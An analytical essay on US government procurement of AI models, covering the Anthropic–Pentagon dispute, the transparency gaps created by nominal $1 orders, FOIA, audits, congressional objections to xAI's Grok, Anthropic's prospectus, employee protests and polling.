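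The designation is therefore no better evidence of disloyalty than the contract was of loyalty. The criticism extends beyond Anthropic's allies on the left. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, presents Judge Rita Lin's August ruling as a warning about officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses and attack them on social media. The appeals court's decision on 25 September shows that judges can find the Pentagon's concerns reasonable, though it settled only whether the law allowed the exclusion.

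### Three readings of the dispute

The Pentagon argues that Anthropic put its ideology above the military's needs. Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and promised a "more patriotic service" from another supplier. On this view, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide what the country's security requires, and a supplier serves the country by delivering what they lawfully ask for.

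This keeps decisions with people who answer to voters, but it means a supplier cannot serve the country by refusing, even when the supplier, not the official, is right about a danger. Joel Thayer supports the Pentagon's position but agreed with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Anthropic thinks a company can serve the country's security while disagreeing with the officials in charge of it. Amodei wrote in March that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". He had already accepted that the department was entitled to choose contractors "most aligned with their vision". He also complained that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential. The threats do not quite contradict each other, because a government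 has most reason to worry about an unreliable supplier when it cannot do without the product. It would still be odd for a government that feared sabotage to force the supplier to deliver.

The problem with Anthropic's reading is that the company decides for itself what democratic values require. On weapons, it offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, though Amodei said the department had not accepted. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. His objection was therefore to today's technology and the lack of safeguards, and he might drop it if the technology improved and safeguards were in place.

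Critics who reject all military work by AI companies would see the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as covering only a small part of the problem. The Google employees who protested in 2018 wrote that their company "should not be in the business of war", and Anthropic was proud of its work on operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it has to trust the Pentagon to respect even the two limits it insisted on. These critics can accept that the refusal was sincere and costly and still think the company harmed the public by taking the contract.

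The critics' position is hardest to defend when a democracy is under attack. Amodei cites Ukraine, which uses partly autonomous weapons against the Russian invasion. If the most careful developers all refused military work, less careful ones would probably do it. The critics can answer that this argument would justify almost any job that someone else is willing to take, and that a company is responsible for what it builds. I see no way to settle this by looking at contracts, because the two sides can agree on every fact about them and still disagree.

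The critics also question whether the national interest is the right standard. Many of the people whom military AI could harm live in other countries, and none of the four meanings gives them much weight. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, partly shares this concern in principle, since its stated mission is to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". By that standard, the foreign cyber defenders who were still waiting for Mythos 5 in July 2026 mattered as much as the American ones who already had it.

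## What the public can find out

Anthropic's lawsuits put draft contract terms, private emails and a security memorandum on the public record. Few dealings between AI developers and the US government reach a court, so outsiders have to piece together the rest from purchase notices, spending data, audits, letters from members of Congress and the companies' own filings.

### Notices and spending data

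Agencies must advertise many planned purchases above $25,000 on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. The health department disclosed there in October 2026 that it planned to keep Claude without a competition. But FedScoop pointed out that it was unclear from the notice alone which existing agreements the award would continue, and neither the department nor Anthropic answered the publication's questions.

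After signing a contract, an agency normally reports it to the Federal Procurement Data System, which feeds the website USAspending.gov. Anyone can look up how much the agency has committed, when and to which company. This is the simplest way to check a contract ceiling against actual spending, but a search for an AI developer can miss most of its sales because the database lists the company that signed the contract. If an agency buys ChatGPT through the distributor Carahsoft, the record is under Carahsoft's name. Military records also appear 90 days late.

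The general reporting rule does not cover "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside most purchasing law, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* (2026). The Pentagon used one for its 2025 award to OpenAI, though it still announced the award and the sum it had committed. But competitors can seldom protest such agreements, so some of the largest AI deals get less outside checking than an ordinary software purchase.

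### What a $1 order avoids

Several duties apply only to purchases above a set threshold. The most important is the micro-purchase threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Agencies must report contracts and orders to the spending database only if they exceed that threshold, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.606 Reporting Data* (2026). Another is the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000, according to Centre Law Group's *Inflation Updates to FAR Thresholds*.

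| Check | Where it begins | Does it apply to a $1 order from the Schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing suppliers' quotes | Above $15,000 | No |
| Entry in the spending database | Above $15,000 for civilian agencies | No, though an agency may report it voluntarily |
| Advance public notice | Above $25,000, with Schedule orders mostly exempt | No |
| Published reasons for considering only one supplier | Above $350,000 for Schedule orders | No |
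| Protest to the Government Accountability Office | No minimum for Schedule orders | Yes, but a rival has little to argue |
| Freedom-of-information request | No minimum | Yes |

The Pentagon's instructions are stricter and require military buyers to report orders under Schedule contracts whatever their value. A $1 order from the Army should therefore appear in the public record, though the Transportation Department would not have to report the same order.

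These thresholds depend on the price an agency pays, not on what the product is worth. Suppose a department orders ChatGPT for 60,000 staff. At the standard licence fee of $180 a year each, the order would cost $10.8 million, and the department would have to compare quotes, report the order and publish its reasons if it considered only one supplier. If the whole order costs $1, a civilian department has to do none of this, although the same number of people use the model and it handles the same records.

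A nominal price therefore reduces scrutiny of individual orders. There is no evidence that the companies chose it for that reason, and the commercial value of a trial is enough to explain it. GSA publicised each offer and said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, but the public lost the details of individual orders, including which offices placed them, when, for how many people and on what terms.

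The new usage-based prices restore some of these checks. At half price, the agency with 10,000 light users in the earlier illustration would pay $49,500 a year. That is enough to require quotes and a spending record, but not a published justification. Purchasing rules forbid agencies from splitting a requirement into small orders to stay under a threshold. But with usage charges and no minimum order, it may be hard to tell an order split on purpose from one that started small and grew.

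### AI inventories

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The practice began under Trump's first administration, and Congress later wrote it into law. An inventory can reveal a tool that doesn't appear in the spending data. FedScoop noted that the health department's 2025 inventory included uses of Claude, though the department had paid only a nominal price for it.

An inventory entry typically describes a tool's purpose and stage of development, and should also describe the safeguards for riskier uses. It does not normally give the price, the contract terms or the number of mistakes the tool has made. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish their individual uses. The inventories also come out only once a year, which is slow for a department that adopted Claude in December, dropped it in March and was using it again by October.

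### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, including its contracts and its emails with a company. It does not apply to companies or to Congress.

For contracts, the main obstacle is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Agencies used to have to show that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if the company customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. An agency must usually warn the company before releasing its commercial records, and the company can object or sue. OpenAI or Anthropic could use this process to try to keep a price per token or a safety test secret. They would find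 it harder to protect an official's reasons for buying the model, though other exemptions may apply.

A successful request can show how advisers arrive at their advice to the government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and its members included Safra Catz, who is now on the President's Council. In December 2019 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Act. The records it released included a presentation on China that called surveillance one of the "first-and-best customers" for AI. Without the lawsuit, the public would have seen the commission's recommendations but not these records.

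### Auditors and bid protests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can inspect agency records that the public cannot see. Its July 2025 report on generative AI found that 11 agencies had listed 282 uses of it in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. The report described the agencies' difficulties in managing AI but did not judge whether a particular developer deserved its contract. GAO's standard right to inspect a commercial supplier's books applies to contracts above $350,000. A reseller's Schedule contract may exceed that amount even when an order under it costs $1, but GAO could learn little from the reseller's books about what it costs OpenAI to run a model.

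Each large agency also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand the agency's records and subpoena a contractor's documents. In January 2026 the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track risks to patients from two AI chat tools that its clinicians used. A spending database cannot reveal this kind of problem. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the Pentagon and the health department. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Their successors may be just as thorough, but the dismissals could make them more cautious.

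A company that could have won a contract may protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), usually within 10 days of learning the grounds for its complaint, and GAO has 100 days to decide. Ask Sage challenged the first one-dollar deals, and its objections on price and security became public within weeks. But most protests end without a published ruling on the merits, and the agency's documents normally go only to lawyers who have promised not to share them, even with their clients.

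The nominal price also weakens this check. A rival can protest a $1 Schedule order, but not on the ground that the agency failed to compare quotes when the rules did not require it to. The rival also may not hear of the order in time to protest. For orders under many other shared contracts, GAO can consider most protests only if the order is worth more than $10 million for civilian agencies or $35 million for the military.

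### Congress and lobbying reports

Any member of Congress can write to an agency and publish the letter. Agencies often ignore letters from individual members, because normally only a committee can issue a subpoena, and the majority party controls the committees. Hearings can reveal more, because witnesses have to give some reply. At one hearing, the official in charge of export controls admitted that other agencies had not formally reviewed the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models.

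Lobbying reports show how much companies spend to influence government officials. A company that employs its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It must then report its spending, the subjects it raised and which agencies or chambers of Congress it contacted. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million in 2025. The year before, OpenAI reported less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million.

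These totals leave out much that readers would want to know. A report might list "AI procurement" without giving the company's position or naming the official it met. Someone also legally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client over three months. A chief executive who phones a cabinet secretary twice a year is well below that threshold, though those calls may matter more than many meetings with junior staff.

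### The objections to Grok

The dispute over Grok in government began with public posts. In July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Within days the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, worth up to $200 million.

GSA seems to have been more hesitant at first. That August, Wired reported that the agency had planned to include xAI among its AI suppliers but dropped the company after the posts. Wired later published an internal email in which a senior GSA official told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the Schedule as soon as possible. The public knows about this because someone gave the email to a journalist; no notice or database would have shown it.

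In late August, more than 30 advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use. They argued that a chatbot with its record could not meet Trump's own requirement that agencies buy truthful and ideologically neutral models. The argument was shrewd because officials could accept it without sharing the groups' politics. But Trump's order was to take effect through guidance that the office had not yet written, so the office could fairly have replied that there was no test to apply yet.

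Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the next month. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025) summarised her concerns. A former Pentagon contracting official had said that the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Musk had access to sensitive contracting and personnel data while he worked for the government. Warren also saw no sign that the contract limited how he could use data about national security or his competitors, and warned that this could make it hard for the Pentagon to change supplier.

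She asked Hegseth to explain by 24 September:

- whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was a government employee
- whether the contract had gone through a review by DOGE, the cost-cutting office he led
- what work xAI would do
- how the Pentagon would use Grok in its operations
- who would answer for any failures

The first question is the most useful, because the answer would bear directly on whether Musk broke conflict-of-interest law and only the people involved can supply it. The senator's point about data is weaker, because the contract was not public and may have contained a limit that outsiders could not see. Publishing the terms would have shown whether it did. She also asked how xAI's contract differed from those of the other three developers, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, press coverage posted on her website.

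The offensive posts are relevant because xAI had released a product without catching an obvious fault, and a military buyer should care about that. But they do not show how the government's version of Grok would behave, since developers often give the same model different instructions and filters for different customers. The Pentagon could have answered concerns about xAI's product by releasing its own test results.

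On 25 September, the day after Warren's deadline, GSA announced that every federal agency could have Grok for $0.42. GSA did not mention the posts in the announcement. Its purchasing chief said that GSA valued xAI and its offer of engineers.

A second round followed in early 2026, after people on X had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. In February, Public Citizen and other groups called on the budget office to suspend Grok across the government, investigate its safety failures and disclose whether anyone had tested it against the neutrality order. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised alarms about Grok. The Pentagon had just reached an agreement with xAI to use it on classified systems.

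Warren wrote again in March, saying that Grok "could pose serious risks to the safety of U.S. military personnel", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI’s Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026). She cited reports that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google searches. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published her requests, which were more specific than before. She asked for the agreement itself, all communications with xAI about it, and details of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems first, and set a deadline of 30 March.

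Asked about this letter, the Pentagon's spokesman told the press the department looked forward to adding Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models. There is little public sign that the Pentagon gave Warren the agreement or that the budget office granted any of the groups' requests. GSA still listed Grok at $0.42 in November 2026. The objections did not stop agencies from buying Grok, which went from no government contracts to classified systems in under a year.

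The objectors established a public record of what the agencies knew and when. If Grok leaks secrets or misleads an analyst, officials will find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen it. Warren may also get another chance to have her questions answered, because Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027 in any chamber they control.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if the prospectus is materially false or misleading, which makes it more reliable than a press release. A developer that stays private does not have to publish anything similar.

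Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. The figure comes from a draft that Reuters saw before the public filing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). In its own filing, SpaceX described strong relationships with US agencies as critical to its business.

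Less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue can still be a large sum. Its third-quarter sales were $17 billion, and at that rate 1% of a year's revenue would be $680 million, more than three times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. 1% of its 2025 revenue would be far less, because the company was much smaller then. The percentage is a poor guide to how much of Anthropic's business depends on the government's goodwill, since sales to defence contractors may not count as agency contracts.

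Anthropic has warned about that wider dependence. It wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from Trump's ban and the Pentagon's designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also cited the June export controls and warned that similar measures could follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warned the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic added that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over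 AI safety*.

These warnings are best read as a list of possibilities. Companies have a legal reason to include every risk they can think of, because investors who lose money cannot easily complain about a danger the prospectus described. The warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. The revenue share is more informative, because the company had no obvious reason to understate it to investors.

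Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also supports the view that Richard Fontaine's conflict of interest as an Anthropic trustee is not mainly financial. It describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the shares through which their trust elects directors carry no economic rights.

### Employees

Employees sometimes know about a military contract before the public does, and they can embarrass an employer that ignores them. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. The organisers checked that signatories worked at the companies but let them stay anonymous.

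OpenAI signed its classified agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March and said the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy. By then OpenAI had strengthened the agreement's surveillance term. Staff pressure may have contributed to that change, but customers and the press were also criticizing the company heavily.

In April more than 600 Google employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. News of Google's classified agreement came out within days. About 0.3% of Google's workforce signed, compared with roughly 4% for the 2018 letter against Project Maven. The smaller share does not prove that employees care less, because some may now support military work and others may think a protest is riskier or less likely to succeed than it was in 2018.

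### Opinion polls

Pollsters ask Americans about AI in general more often than about the companies their government buys from. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People who distrust both may not be reassured by a contract between them, but Pew did not ask about that.

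In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed. The wording may favour the first answer, since few people want to oppose safety, and respondents didn't have to say how much delay they would accept. Even so, a majority that large suggests that the public doesn't see the national interest in AI mainly as a race.
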